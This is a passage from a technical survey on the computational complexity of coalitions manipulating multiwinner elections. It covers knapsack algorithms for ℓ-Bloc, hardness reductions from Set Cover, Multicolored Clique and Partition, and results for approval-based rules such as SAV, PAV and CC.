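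The coalition can handle this case with another knapsack. Let j be the number of open seats and h the number of certain winners and out-of-reach candidates. The approvals still to be placed, once x has its share, must be no more than

rj + rh + (the sum of need − 1 over the candidates within reach who are left out).

The sum of (need − 1) over all candidates within reach is fixed, so this condition caps the same sum over the chosen candidates. The coalition must again find the most valuable j items within a weight limit.

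Bredereck and colleagues used a second knapsack for this case in 2017. *Algorithmic Aspects of Resource Allocation and Multiwinner Voting* (Kaczmarczyk, 2021) gives a later version of the proof in full. That version instead takes the most valuable candidates within reach and rejects the guess if the spare approvals do not fit. In the four-candidate election, this shortcut tries c with d, rejects the guess and never tries a with d. The best committee it finds is {b, c}, worth 5.

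The shortcut is safe when ℓ ≤ k. The manipulators can then elect any achievable committee without approving any losers, so for at least one correct guess they can give all their spare approvals to winners. When ℓ > k, the algorithm needs the second knapsack, but the problem can still be solved in polynomial time.

### When all manipulators can cast the same ballot

Under SNTV, each manipulator can approve only one candidate, so a coalition that wants to help two candidates has to split its votes. Suppose candidates a, b, c and d have three honest votes each, and two manipulators want to elect c and d to two seats, with ties broken in favour of a and b. The manipulators succeed if one votes for c and the other for d. If both vote for c, the tie-break gives the second seat to a or b.

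The manipulators also had to cast different ballots from each other in both the six-candidate election, where ℓ was smaller than k, and the four-candidate election, where ℓ was larger than k. If the two manipulators in the six-candidate election had to vote identically, they could do no better than to approve e and f, which would elect a committee worth 19 instead of 20.

Under Bloc, where ℓ = k, identical ballots are always enough. Take any ballots that elect a committee S. If some manipulator does not approve a member c of S, at least one of their k approvals goes to a candidate outside S, and they can move it to c. This raises a winner's score and lowers a loser's, so S still wins. After enough of these swaps, every manipulator approves exactly the members of S.

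The coalition therefore needs to find only a committee. It no longer has to divide its approvals among the members, because each member gets r of them. Bredereck and colleagues use this to build a much faster algorithm, which sorts the candidates by honest approvals, with ties in the tie-breaking order, and guesses the strongest candidate who will lose. Everyone stronger than this candidate must win. The coalition fills the remaining seats with the most valuable of the weaker candidates who would overtake the strongest loser with r more approvals.

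If the six-candidate election used Bloc, each voter would approve three candidates, and eight honest voters could produce the same scores. With ties broken in the coalition's favour, the candidates from strongest to weakest are a, b, c, d, e, f, and the algorithm must check four guesses.

| Strongest loser | Certain winners | Best choice for the other seats | Committee's value |
|---|---|---|---|
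| a | none | c, e, f | **23** |
| b | a | e, f | 19 |
| c | a, b | e | 12 |
| d | a, b, c | none | 9 |

Both manipulators approve c, e and f, who finish with six, five and five approvals. Candidates a and b also have five but lose the tie-break. The coalition now gets its three favourites because it can cast six approvals instead of four.

The algorithm makes at most k + 1 guesses, and each takes one pass through the candidates. Including the time to count the honest ballots and add up the manipulators' utilities, it takes on the order of m(m + r + n) steps. For 50 candidates and 100 voters in total, that is about 7,500 steps.

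The same method finds the best identical ballots when ℓ < k if it is limited to guesses with at least k − ℓ certain winners. A coalition might prefer identical ballots if it can send only one set of instructions to all its members, but it may get a worse committee.

### Why this knapsack is easy

Manipulating cumulative voting also requires solving a knapsack problem, which makes it NP-hard even for a single manipulator. The knapsack problem is almost the same under both voting rules, but the weights can be much larger under cumulative voting.

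The table method takes time proportional to the number of columns, and so to the capacity of the bag. Under cumulative voting, the capacity is the number of points on a ballot, and each extra digit in that number makes the table about ten times wider. If each voter has 10³⁰ points, the number takes only 31 digits to write, but the table needs about 10³⁰ columns.

Under ℓ-Bloc, a candidate never needs more than r approvals from the coalition. The input lists a separate utility function for each of the r manipulators, so r cannot be exponential in the length of the input. The utilities can be very large without enlarging the table, because the algorithm stores them as entries and only adds and compares them.

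Large numbers can reappear if votes are weighted. Suppose a coalition of total weight W votes under SNTV for two seats, with ties broken in its favour. Two rivals each have honest votes totalling W/2, and the coalition's two preferred candidates have none. To elect both, the manipulators must split into two groups of equal weight, which is the Partition problem again. The weighted problem is easy with one seat, so adding a second is enough to make it hard.

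### How the running time depends on the number of seats

For unweighted votes, the general algorithm solves a knapsack in about k²mr steps for each guess. There are m possible last winners and at most n + r possible values of z, which gives a total on the order of

k²m²r(n + r).

This is the bound in Kaczmarczyk's thesis. The 2019 version by Bredereck and colleagues omits the factor r and gives k²m²(n + r), although its estimate for one knapsack is also k²mr. For 50 candidates, ten seats and 100 voters, ten of them manipulators, the correct formula gives 250 million steps instead of 25 million.

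The algorithm can skip the knapsack for most of these guesses. A candidate with s(x) honest approvals finishes with between s(x) and s(x) + r approvals, so only r + 1 values of z are possible for each last winner. In the same election, this reduces the number of knapsacks from 5,000 to at most 550, which take about 27.5 million steps in total.

A larger committee alone therefore does not make ℓ-Bloc hard to manipulate for a coalition that adds up its members' utilities. The algorithm's running time grows only with the square of the committee size k, although the number of possible committees can grow exponentially. With 100 candidates, 20 seats and ten manipulators, the algorithm needs about 440 million steps to find the best committee the coalition can elect. At a million steps a second, that would take about seven minutes, whereas checking every committee at the same rate would take millions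 of years.

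## Protecting the least satisfied manipulator

Under ℓ-Bloc, manipulation becomes NP-hard if the coalition is egalitarian, meaning that it judges a committee by what the least satisfied manipulator gets from it. Even choosing among tied committees is hard, before anyone fills in a ballot.

### Choosing among tied committees

Bredereck and colleagues proved that this choice is easy for a pessimistic egalitarian coalition and NP-hard for an optimistic one.

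A pessimistic coalition must find the tied committee with the lowest egalitarian value, which it can do by considering its members one at a time. For each member, it fills the open seats with the pending candidates that member values least, then adds up the member's utility from these and any confirmed candidates. The committee with the lowest of these r totals wins. Suppose the four classical pieces from the jury example are tied for two seats. The worst pair for the Beethoven fan is the two Mozart concertos, worth 4, and the worst pair for the Mozart fan is the two Beethoven pieces, worth 3. The two Beethoven pieces therefore win, with an egalitarian value of 3. Sorting the candidates once for each member takes on the order of r·m log m steps.

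The method works because it makes no difference which of two minimums comes first:

min over committees S of (min over manipulators i of u_i(S)) = min over i of (min over S of u_i(S)).

Here u_i(S) is manipulator i's total utility from S. An optimistic coalition wants the committee that gives its least satisfied member the highest utility. It cannot, in general, calculate that utility by finding the most each manipulator could get separately and taking the lowest of those values, because different manipulators may need different committees. The Beethoven fan's best pair gives that fan 15 and the Mozart fan's best pair gives that fan 12, but no pair gives both fans more than 8.

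### Covering every member

The proof that the optimistic choice is hard starts from Set Cover, which here is the problem of hiring a few applicants who together speak many languages. Suppose a company has six regional offices and two vacancies for interpreters, and four applicants, a, b, c and d, are tied. The six office managers form the coalition. Each manager wants at least one new interpreter who speaks their office's language, so they value an applicant at 1 if the applicant speaks it and at 0 otherwise.

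| Manager's language | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bengali | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Czech | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Danish | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Estonian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Finnish | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a threshold of q = 1, the coalition needs a pair that gives every manager at least 1, and only {b, c} does. Applicant a speaks more languages than anyone else, but hiring a means the other hire must speak both Estonian and Finnish, and no applicant does. A utilitarian coalition would still hire a, because a paired with any other applicant is worth 7 in total, while {b, c} is worth 6.

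Any Set Cover problem translates in the same way. Each set becomes a pending candidate, each element becomes a manipulator, and a manipulator values a candidate at 1 exactly when the set contains the element. The number of seats, k, is the number of sets allowed. A committee of k candidates gives every manipulator at least 1 if and only if the corresponding sets together contain every element. If fewer than k sets are enough, the coalition can fill the remaining seats with any other candidates. A fast method for optimistic tie-breaking would therefore solve Set Cover quickly.

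The translation also preserves the parameter, because k is both the number of sets chosen and the number of seats. Set Cover is W[2]-hard when parameterized by k, so optimistic egalitarian tie-breaking is too, even when all utilities are 0 or 1 and each manipulator needs only one acceptable winner.

### From ties to ballots

The hardness of optimistic tie-breaking does not by itself make manipulation hard, because an election might break ties by a fixed order, or the coalition might be able to avoid a tie. Bredereck and colleagues therefore constructed elections in which the coalition's ballots, rather than the tie-breaking rule, determine the committee.

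They choose the honest ballots so that the candidates fall into three groups with widely separated scores:

| Candidates | Honest approvals | Most approvals they can finish with |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | at least 2r + 3 | no limit needed |
| Pending | r + 2 | 2r + 2 |
| Dummies | at most 1 | r + 1 |

However the r manipulators vote, every confirmed candidate finishes ahead of every pending one, and every pending candidate finishes ahead of every dummy. All the confirmed candidates therefore win, and the remaining seats go to pending candidates. If the coalition gives one approval to each pending candidate it wants, those candidates finish with r + 3 approvals and the other pending candidates stay at r + 2, so the chosen candidates win without a tie.

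In the hiring example, suppose the company uses SNTV. With six managers, each applicant needs eight honest votes, so there must be 32 honest voters. One manager votes for b and another for c, which gives b and c nine votes each, while a and d have eight. The other four managers could also vote for b or c, but when ballots contain many approvals, the winners may not be able to take all the spare approvals. The construction therefore adds dummy candidates with no honest approvals, enough that each spare approval can go to a different one.

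Honest voters must also approve exactly ℓ candidates, so each gives one approval to a candidate who needs it and any others to new dummy candidates. If the coalition has too few approvals to fill all the open seats, the construction adds at most k manipulators who value every candidate at q. Any committee satisfies them, so they contribute approvals without changing which committees are acceptable.

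The coalition can now reach the threshold exactly when some set of pending candidates would have satisfied everyone in the original tie. The tie-breaking rule makes no difference, because the coalition can elect a satisfactory committee outright if one exists, and no rule can produce one otherwise. Manipulating ℓ-Bloc is therefore NP-hard for egalitarian coalitions under every tie-breaking rule, and W[2]-hard when parameterized by the number of seats.

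This includes pessimistic tie-breaking, where the result of a tie is easy to compute. A pessimistic coalition still wants the best committee it can guarantee. In these elections it can guarantee any committee made up of the confirmed candidates and enough pending ones to fill the remaining seats, so it faces the same choice as an optimistic coalition after a tie.

### Few seats and few manipulators

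The Set Cover construction has a manipulator for every element, so it needs large coalitions. Bredereck and colleagues used a second construction to show that the problem may also be hard for a small coalition filling a few seats. This construction starts from Multicolored Clique, a W[1]-hard version of the friendship problem. There are h teams of y people each (usually described as colours), and the task is to choose one person from each team so that everyone chosen is friends with everyone else chosen.

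The election has a candidate for every person, one for every friendship between members of different teams, and one confirmed candidate. There is one seat for each team, one for each pair of teams, and one for the confirmed candidate, so k = h + h(h−1)/2 + 1. The threshold is q = y + 1.

Each team has a manipulator who values the confirmed candidate at y and every member of that team at 1. This manipulator reaches y + 1 only if a team member wins a seat. Similarly, each pair of teams has a manipulator who needs at least one friendship between those two teams on the committee. There are exactly as many of these manipulators as open seats, and no candidate helps two of them, so the committee must contain exactly one member of each team and one friendship from each pair of teams.

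The chosen friendships might still involve people who were not chosen. To prevent this, the construction numbers the members of each team from 1 to y and adds two manipulators for every team i and every other team j. One values person number x of team i at x and each of that person's friendships with team j at q − x. The other values the person at q − x and the friendships at x. Both value all other candidates at 0.

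If the committee contains person x of team i and a friendship between team j and person x′ of team i, the two manipulators get

x + (q − x′) and (q − x) + x′.

These totals add up to 2q, so if one is above q, the other is below it. Both reach q only when x = x′, that is, when the chosen friendship involves the chosen person. For example, with y = 3 and q = 4, choosing person 2 and a friendship of person 3 gives one manipulator 2 + 1 = 3, which is less than q, and the other 2 + 3 = 5. A committee that satisfies the whole coalition therefore consists of one person from each team, all friends with one another, and the friendships between them.

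For three teams, the construction uses 18 manipulators and seven seats, whatever the size of the teams. Larger teams increase only the number of candidates and the size of the utilities. Since r and k depend only on h, optimistic egalitarian tie-breaking is W[1]-hard for r + k. The reduction from tie-breaking to manipulation keeps k the same and adds at most k manipulators, so ℓ-Bloc manipulation is also W[1]-hard for r + k under every tie-breaking rule.

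Therefore, if FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm can remove r and k from the exponent of the running time. A sharper claim about how large the exponent must be for Clique relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has been refuted, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity. Researchers still prove W[1]-hardness to mark the limits of fixed-parameter algorithms, as Siam (2026) does in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT*.

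### Two manipulators are enough

W[1]-hardness for r + k does not rule out a polynomial algorithm for coalitions of two, because the running time could have r in the exponent. If utilities may be large, however, the problem is NP-hard even for two manipulators. Like the last construction, the proof gives two members opposite interests and sets the threshold so that neither can gain at the other's expense.

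Suppose a Bloc election has two manipulators and 2k candidates, all with the same number of approvals from honest voters. If both manipulators approve the same k candidates, those candidates win without a tie, so the coalition can elect any committee it likes. Suppose also that the first manipulator values candidate c at a_c and the second at M − a_c, where M is the same for all candidates. For k = 2 and M = 7, the utilities might be as follows.

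| Candidate | First manipulator | Second manipulator |
|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | 6 |
| x | 6 | 1 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 3 |

Every candidate is worth 7 to the coalition, so every committee is worth 14 and a utilitarian coalition would not care which one it elects. With an egalitarian threshold of q = 7, each manipulator must get exactly half of the 14. The committees {w, x} and {y, z} give them 7 each, but any other committee leaves one of them with 5 or less.

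If a committee is worth A to the first manipulator, it is worth kM − A to the second. With q = kM/2, the first needs A to be at least kM/2 and the second needs it to be at most kM/2, so A must equal kM/2. If M is twice the average of the 2k numbers a_c, they add up to kM, and the coalition succeeds exactly when the numbers can be split into two groups of k with equal sums.

This is a version of the Partition problem in which both groups must have the same size, and that requirement does not make it easier. Any list of N numbers that may be split into groups of any size can be extended with N zeros and split into two groups of N. The zeros fill each group up to N numbers without changing its sum. A fast method for the coalition of two would therefore solve Partition quickly.

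The utilities must also be non-negative integers. Multiplying the list by 2k makes M an integer, and adding a large enough constant to every number makes M at least as large as any of them. Neither change affects which groups of k have equal sums.

Like Partition, this problem is hard only if the numbers are large. If they are small, the coalition can fill in a table whose entry in row i and column w is the most that the second manipulator can get from i candidates worth exactly w to the first. Each further manipulator adds a dimension to the table. With utilities of at most 100 and seven seats, a manipulator's total can take 701 values, so a coalition of 18 would need 17 of these dimensions, or about 10⁴⁸ entries in each row. When utilities are small, this method takes polynomial time for any constant number r of manipulators, but r is in the exponent. The Multicolored Clique construction,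 where utilities never exceed the size of a team, suggests that r has to stay there.

### Coalitions that use few different numbers

A coalition's task is easier if it has few members and they assign only a few different utilities. It can then group candidates into types, with two candidates sharing a type if every manipulator values them equally. With r manipulators and d different utility values, there are at most d^r types. Candidates of the same type are interchangeable in a tie, so the coalition only has to decide how many of each type to elect.

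Bredereck and colleagues express this decision as an integer program, a list of linear conditions on whole-number variables. Let x_t be the number of winners of type t, N_t the number of available candidates of that type, and u_i(t) the utility that manipulator i gives each of them. If all k seats are open, the program is:

maximise s, subject to

- x_t ≤ N_t for every type t,
- Σ_t x_t = k,
- Σ_t u_i(t)·x_t ≥ s for every manipulator i.

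The last condition keeps s no higher than any manipulator's total, so the largest possible s is the best egalitarian value. Confirmed candidates reduce the number of open seats and add a constant to each manipulator's total.

Suppose two manipulators with 0/1 utilities have to fill five seats from nine tied candidates. Both like one candidate, only the first manipulator likes another five, and only the second likes the remaining three. There are 126 possible committees, but the coalition only has to decide how many candidates of each of these three types to elect. The best committee has the candidate both like and two of each other type, which gives each manipulator a utility of 3. No committee gives both manipulators at least 4, because that would require a total utility of 8, and five winners can provide at most 6.

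Integer programs are NP-hard in general, but Lenstra proved in 1983 that an algorithm can solve them in time f(p) times a polynomial in the length of the program, where p is the number of variables. Here p is at most d^r + 1, including one variable for s, so optimistic egalitarian tie-breaking is fixed-parameter tractable for the combined parameter r + d. The utilities can be very large, because the polynomial factor depends only on how many digits they have. Large utilities caused difficulty in the argument with two manipulators because almost every candidate could have a different one.

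Both parts of the parameter must be small, because a reduction from Set Cover shows that the problem is hard with only two utility values, and a reduction from equal partition shows that it is hard with only two manipulators. The number of applicant types also grows quickly with the size of the coalition. With 0/1 utilities, the six office managers could have at most 64 types of applicant, however many people apply, but ten managers could have 1,024 and 20 managers could have more than a million. With ten possible utilities, five managers are enough for 100,000. With known methods, f grows at least exponentially in the number of variables, so Lenstra's theorem gives a practical guarantee only for very small coalitions.

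For manipulation, the integer program must also account for approvals, because candidates of the same type may have different honest scores. When a fixed order breaks ties, the coalition can again guess the last winner and that candidate's final score. It then divides each type into groups by how many approvals a candidate needs and whether the candidate comes before or after the last winner in the tie-breaking order. This gives about 2r variables per type. The limits on needed and spare approvals are the same as in the knapsack algorithm for total utility, but the integer program keeps a separate utility total for each manipulator.

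Egalitarian tie-breaking has no fixed order, so the coalition cannot identify the last winner in advance. Bredereck and colleagues instead guess three numbers: the lowest winning score z, how many candidates the coalition lifts above z, and how many finish with exactly z. There are at most (n + r)m² combinations, and each gives one integer program.

Under optimistic tie-breaking, the program chooses which of the candidates tied on z get the last seats. Under pessimistic tie-breaking, it must find the worst outcome for each manipulator while also deciding which candidates will tie. Extra variables record a separate selection from the tied candidates for each manipulator. Yes-or-no variables prevent this selection from including a candidate of one type until it has used up every type that the manipulator values less. The value s must not exceed any manipulator's total from their worst selection.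 These conditions encode the simple method for pessimistic tie-breaking within the larger search. Both versions of the problem are fixed-parameter tractable for r + d.

### What makes the problem hard

With one manipulator, the egalitarian value of a committee is that manipulator's utility, so the algorithm for maximising total utility finds the best ballot in polynomial time. The same algorithm works for a larger coalition if all its members have the same utility function. Egalitarian manipulation can therefore be computationally hard only if the members' utility functions differ.

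With one seat, disagreement among the manipulators does not make manipulation computationally harder, because the coalition can merge its members' utilities into a single function. With several seats, the coalition can still do this under candidate-wise egalitarian evaluation, but not under ordinary egalitarian evaluation.

If the number of seats k is constant, the coalition can usually examine every committee, because there are at most m^k of them, which is polynomial in m. To test whether it can elect a particular committee S, it runs the algorithm for total utility with a value of 1 for each member of S and 0 for everyone else, and checks whether the result is k. This is sufficient when ties follow a fixed order. Under optimistic tie-breaking, S only has to be among the tied committees, so the test breaks ties in favour of its members.

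Pessimistic egalitarian tie-breaking requires a different argument because a coalition that cannot prevent a tie gets the worst of the tied committees. When ℓ ≤ k, the coalition can restrict itself to ballots that approve only members of some committee S. To see this, take any successful ballots and let S be one of the tied committees. A ballot that approves an outsider must omit some member of S, so the manipulator can move the approval to that member. This raises the total score of S by one point and no other committee's score by more, so no new committee joins the tie. The coalition then has to try at most (r + 1)^k divisions of approvals for each S, and it can evaluate each result with the easy method for pessimistic ties.

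When ℓ > k, pessimistic egalitarian tie-breaking can make the problem hard even with only two seats, because the coalition may have to control a tie among many candidates. Suppose each voter approves all candidates but one, and all candidates have the same honest score. The candidates approved by every manipulator then tie for first place. If some pair of candidates would give a manipulator too little utility, the coalition must leave out at least one of the two. Otherwise, the tie-breaking rule will elect that pair or one at least as bad.

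Choosing whom to leave out can be as hard as Vertex Cover, the problem of choosing s people so that every friendship involves at least one of them. Take a network of N people, with s at most N − 2. The candidates are these N people and N + 1 − s outsiders. Each person v corresponds to a manipulator who values v at 0, v's friends at 1 and everyone else at 2. One more manipulator values the people in the network at 1 and the outsiders at 0. With q = 2, the unacceptable pairs are exactly the pairs of friends and the pairs that include an outsider. The N + 1 manipulators can leave out N + 1 candidates. They must leave out all N + 1 − s outsiders, so they can leave out only s people from the network to cover all the friendships.

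Apart from this case, egalitarian manipulation of ℓ-Bloc becomes hard only when the coalition's members disagree and the committee size can grow. In the Bloc election where the honest voters give every candidate the same score, two manipulators can elect any committee by approving its members, and the hard part is deciding which committee would satisfy them both. By contrast, two manipulators in a single-winner Borda election know whom they want to elect, but may be unable to find ballots whose combined points make that candidate win.

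## Coalitions under approval-based and proportional rules

Under ℓ-Bloc, every ballot contains the same number of approvals. Other committee rules let voters approve as many candidates as they like, and some divide the seats among groups of voters instead of letting the largest group take them all. Under some of these rules, computing how a coalition should vote may be hard even if its members agree on everything, while under others even determining the winners is hard.

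### Four ways to count approvals

Approval voting (AV) gives each candidate one point per approval and elects the k highest scorers. The American Mathematical Society uses it. Satisfaction approval voting (SAV), which Brams and Kilgour proposed in 2010, gives each voter one point to split equally among the candidates they approve.

Proportional approval voting (PAV) scores whole committees. Each voter adds 1 point for the first committee member they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The approval version of the Chamberlin–Courant rule (CC) counts only the first, so a committee's score is the number of voters who approve at least one member. The Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele described both rules in 1895.

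Suppose ten voters elect three of six candidates. Five voters approve a₁, a₂ and a₃, three approve b₁ and b₂, and two approve only c. Each rule elects a different kind of committee:

| Committee | AV | SAV | PAV | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three a's | **15** | 5 | 9.17 | 5 |
| Two a's and c | 12 | **5.33** | 9.5 | 7 |
| Two a's and one b | 13 | 4.83 | **10.5** | 8 |
| One a, one b and c | 10 | 5.17 | 10 | **10** |

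Under approval voting, the largest group takes every seat. Satisfaction approval voting gives a seat to candidate c, whose two supporters approve only c and so don't split their points. Proportional approval voting divides the seats roughly in proportion to group size, and the Chamberlin–Courant rule gives every voter one approved winner.

### Leaving a safe winner off the ballot

If each voter cares only about how many of their approved candidates win, a single voter cannot gain from a false ballot under AV but sometimes can under SAV, PAV and CC. *Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2014) gives an example for SAV that also works for PAV and CC. Six voters fill two seats, and ties go to the committee that comes first alphabetically. One voter likes a and b, three approve only a, one approves only c, and one approves b and c. If the first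 voter approves both a and b, then a and c win, but if that voter approves only b, then a and b win.

If the first voter approves both a and b, the committee is {a, c}. If this voter approves only b, {a, b} ties with {a, c} and wins the tie-break. Candidate a wins either way, so the voter can help b more by leaving a off the ballot. Under SAV, b then gets a whole point from this voter instead of half. Under PAV and CC, the voter no longer counts as already represented by a.

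A voter may be able to gain by dropping an approved candidate without knowing all the other ballots. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2026) describes an election with six voters, three candidates and two seats in which a voter who approves c₁ and c₂ can safely drop c₁. Whatever the unknown ballots are, neither candidate loses a seat as a result, and in some cases c₂ wins the seat that c₃ would have taken.

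### When the coalition agrees on the winners

Aziz and colleagues also studied coalitions with a shared aim, either to get one particular candidate elected or to elect an exact committee. Both are easy under AV, because the manipulators can do no better than to approve exactly the candidates they want. For the same reason, a coalition that wants to maximise its total utility under AV can use the algorithm for Bloc. (*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* describes all the coalition problems for ℓ-Bloc as hard, which overlooks the easy case of total utility.)

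Electing one candidate is just as easy under SAV, since every manipulator can give that candidate a whole point. Electing a committee is harder and can require the manipulators to cast different ballots, as in an example from Aziz and colleagues. Seven candidates, a to g, compete for three seats. One honest voter approves a and b, and three approve d, e, f and g, who therefore have 3/4 of a point each. Two manipulators want to elect a, b and c. If both approve all three, c gets only 2/3 of a point and loses. If one approves c and the other approves a and b, then a, b and c each get 1 point and win, which no two identical ballots can achieve.

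An SAV ballot splits one point equally among the candidates it approves. The coalition has to combine fractions of different sizes so that every candidate it wants finishes high enough. Aziz and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard if both the number of manipulators and the number of seats can grow, so extra seats can make manipulation hard even for a coalition that has already chosen its committee. They reduce from Permutation Sum, the problem also used to prove that manipulating Borda is hard for two manipulators.

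Manipulation is computationally easier for small coalitions. Aziz and colleagues found a polynomial algorithm for two manipulators, and a table similar to the one for ℓ-Bloc works for any constant number r of manipulators if ties follow a fixed order. The algorithm tries every combination of how many candidates each manipulator approves, who wins the last seat and which manipulators approve that candidate. Each combination fixes the last winner's score. The algorithm then goes through the other candidates one at a time and tries every set of manipulators who might approve each one. The table records the number of seats filled, the approvals each manipulator has used and the highest total utility so far, so it has on the order of k·mʳ entries for each combination.

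Aziz and colleagues also state, without a full proof, that a single manipulator cannot find the SAV ballot with the highest utility in polynomial time unless P = NP. This cannot be right when ties are broken in a fixed order, because with r = 1 the table gives that ballot in polynomial time.

A single manipulator faces an NP-hard problem under reweighted approval voting (RAV), a version of PAV that fills the seats one at a time. In each round, the ballot of a voter who already has j approved winners counts 1/(j + 1), and the candidate with the highest total takes the next seat. The winners are easy to compute, but every approval can change who wins an early seat and therefore how much the other ballots count in later rounds.

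In another example from Aziz and colleagues, a manipulator wants candidate a to win one of two seats. The eight honest ballots are {b, d}, {c, d}, {a, b, c, d}, {b, c, d} twice, {a, b}, {c} and {a}. If the manipulator approves only a, then b, c and d have five approvals each, and b wins the first seat on an alphabetical tie-break. Ballots that include b then count half, so c beats a for the second seat by 3.5 to 3. If the manipulator also approves d, then d wins the first seat with six approvals. Ballots that include d then count half, so a, b and c tie at 3, and a wins the tie-break.

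The hardness proof extends this idea to 3-SAT. For each variable, two candidates compete for a seat, one representing true and the other false, and the manipulator's approvals decide which one wins. The favoured candidate wins the last seat only if these choices satisfy every clause.

### Measuring success without utilities

Yang (2023), in *Complexity of Manipulating and Controlling Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, studied coalitions whose members want different candidates. Each manipulator i has a set Aᵢ of candidates they truly approve, and compares any new committee W′ with the current winner W. In the cardinality version of the problem, the coalition succeeds if

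|Aᵢ ∩ W′| > |Aᵢ ∩ W| for every manipulator i and every winning committee W′.

Every manipulator must end up with more approved winners than before, however the rule breaks ties. In the subset version, each manipulator must keep every winner they already approve of and gain at least one more. Yang has in mind elections where voters see a provisional result and can then change their ballots.

A third version assumes that the rule draws one of the tied committees at random. For every number j, the chance of getting at least j approved winners must not fall for any manipulator, and for some j it must rise.

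Yang proved that all three versions are NP-hard under AV, SAV, net-satisfaction approval voting (NSAV) and minimax approval voting (MAV). NSAV is a version of SAV in which each voter also takes away one point, split equally among the candidates they do not approve. For each voter, MAV counts the candidates who are on the voter's ballot or on the committee but not on both. It elects the committee for which the largest of these counts is as small as possible.

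The reduction for AV starts from Vertex Cover on networks where everyone has exactly three friends. Each person becomes a candidate, and each friendship becomes a manipulator who approves the two friends. Four honest voters all approve the same k additional candidates, where k is both the number of seats and the maximum size of the cover. If everyone votes sincerely, these k candidates win with four approvals each, against three for every other candidate, so no manipulator approves of any winner.

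For example, nine manipulators might each sincerely approve one of a₁, a₂ and a₃ and one of b₁, b₂ and b₃, with a different pair for each manipulator. Four honest voters approve x, y and z, who win the three seats if the manipulators vote sincerely. If all nine manipulators instead vote for the three a's, each a gets nine approvals, and every manipulator gains a winner they sincerely approve. Electing the three b's would also work. Any other committee leaves out at least one a and one b, so the manipulator who sincerely approves those two has no approved winner.

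In the general construction, the manipulators outnumber the honest voters and can elect any k people they like. They all gain exactly when those k people cover every friendship. The difficulty is finding such a committee, for which there is no known fast method. For MAV, Yang proved that the problem remains NP-hard with only one honest voter.

### Comparison with egalitarian evaluation

Suppose each manipulator values approved candidates at 1 and all others at 0. A coalition that succeeds in Yang's sense always raises the egalitarian value of the committee, because every manipulator gets at least one more approved winner. But a coalition can raise the egalitarian value without succeeding in Yang's sense. For example, if one manipulator has three approved winners and another has none, a committee that gives them two each raises the egalitarian value from 0 to 2, but the first manipulator loses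 an approved winner.

Yang's condition becomes egalitarian if the coalition measures each member's utility as the gain over the current result, as described earlier. The cardinality version then requires an egalitarian value of at least 1 under pessimistic tie-breaking.

In the subset version, each manipulator must also raise from 1 to k the value of every approved candidate who already has a seat, before measuring gains. If the manipulator loses one of these candidates, new winners can at best offset the loss, so the gain is less than 1.

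Yang's definition does not require the manipulators to put their preferences on a common scale, so no member can influence the choice by exaggerating utilities. But under this definition, a manipulation succeeds only if every member gains. A voter whose approved candidates already fill every seat cannot gain any more, so a coalition that includes this voter never succeeds, even if the voter could help the others without losing anything.

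*An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (2024) counts a coalition's manipulation as successful if at least one member gains and none loses, so some members may help without gaining anything themselves. The paper proves that, in general, no rule can both prevent such manipulation and guarantee that k candidates win when every voter approves exactly those k.

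### Small coalitions and short candidate lists

Yang also found polynomial algorithms for the cardinality and subset versions under AV, SAV and NSAV when the number of manipulators is constant. Under AV, the manipulators need to consider only identical ballots. If some set of ballots works, they can replace it with identical ballots that approve every confirmed winner approved on at least one original ballot, plus pending candidates approved on at least one, up to the number of open seats. The candidates approved on the new ballots lose no points and no other candidate gains any, so any committee that wins with the new ballots was already winning or tied with the original ones.

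The coalition can then sort the candidates into types according to which manipulators truly approve them. Candidates of the same type are equally good for every member and differ only in their honest scores. Yang proved that, when each type is sorted by score, the common ballot never needs more than two unbroken runs of candidates from any type. With r manipulators there are at most 2ʳ types, so trying every start and end point means checking about m^(4·2ʳ) combinations, which is polynomial in m if r is constant.

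By contrast, egalitarian manipulation of ℓ-Bloc can be NP-hard even with only two manipulators, because their utilities may be large enough to encode the Partition problem. In Yang's model, manipulators only count the winners they approve of, so their preferences cannot encode large numbers.

The polynomial algorithm is still impractical. For two manipulators and 50 candidates, the bound is 50¹⁶, or about 1.5 × 10²⁷ combinations. Trying every possible common ballot means testing only 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, ballots. The problem is therefore also fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates, however many manipulators there are. With 20 candidates, there are about a million ballots to test.

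Under SAV and NSAV, the manipulators may need to cast different ballots. Yang's algorithm for elections with few candidates guesses which committees will tie for first place, then uses an integer program to check whether the coalition can produce that result. The program has a variable for each pairing of a manipulator's true approval set with a ballot that manipulator might cast. Ten candidates give 2²⁰ variables (about a million), so the algorithm shows only that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

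### When the winners are hard to find

Aziz and colleagues proved that finding a winning committee under PAV is NP-hard even if every voter approves only two candidates. The same task was already known to be NP-hard under CC. Yang showed that even finding out whether one candidate is sure of a seat is hard under both rules.

A network in which everyone has t friends can be turned into an election. Each person is a candidate, and each friendship is a voter who approves the two friends. Another t voters approve only an extra candidate, p. Every candidate has t approvals, so a committee of k can score at most kt, and it reaches this score only if no voter approves two of its members. If the network contains k people who are all strangers to each other, they form a winning committee without p. Otherwise, every committee without p includes two friends, and replacing one of them with p raises its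 score.

Candidate p is therefore sure of a seat exactly when no k people in the network are mutual strangers. A "no" answer is easy to check if someone names the k strangers, but there is no known short proof of a "yes". This problem is coNP-hard, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. For PAV, Aziz and colleagues had already proved that electing one candidate and electing an exact committee are both coNP-hard even without manipulators.

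Manipulation problems are in NP when a rule's winners are easy to compute, because anyone can check a coalition's plan by tallying the false ballots with the others. Coalitions face an added obstacle under PAV and CC, where winners are hard to compute and the ballots alone may not be enough to verify that a plan works.

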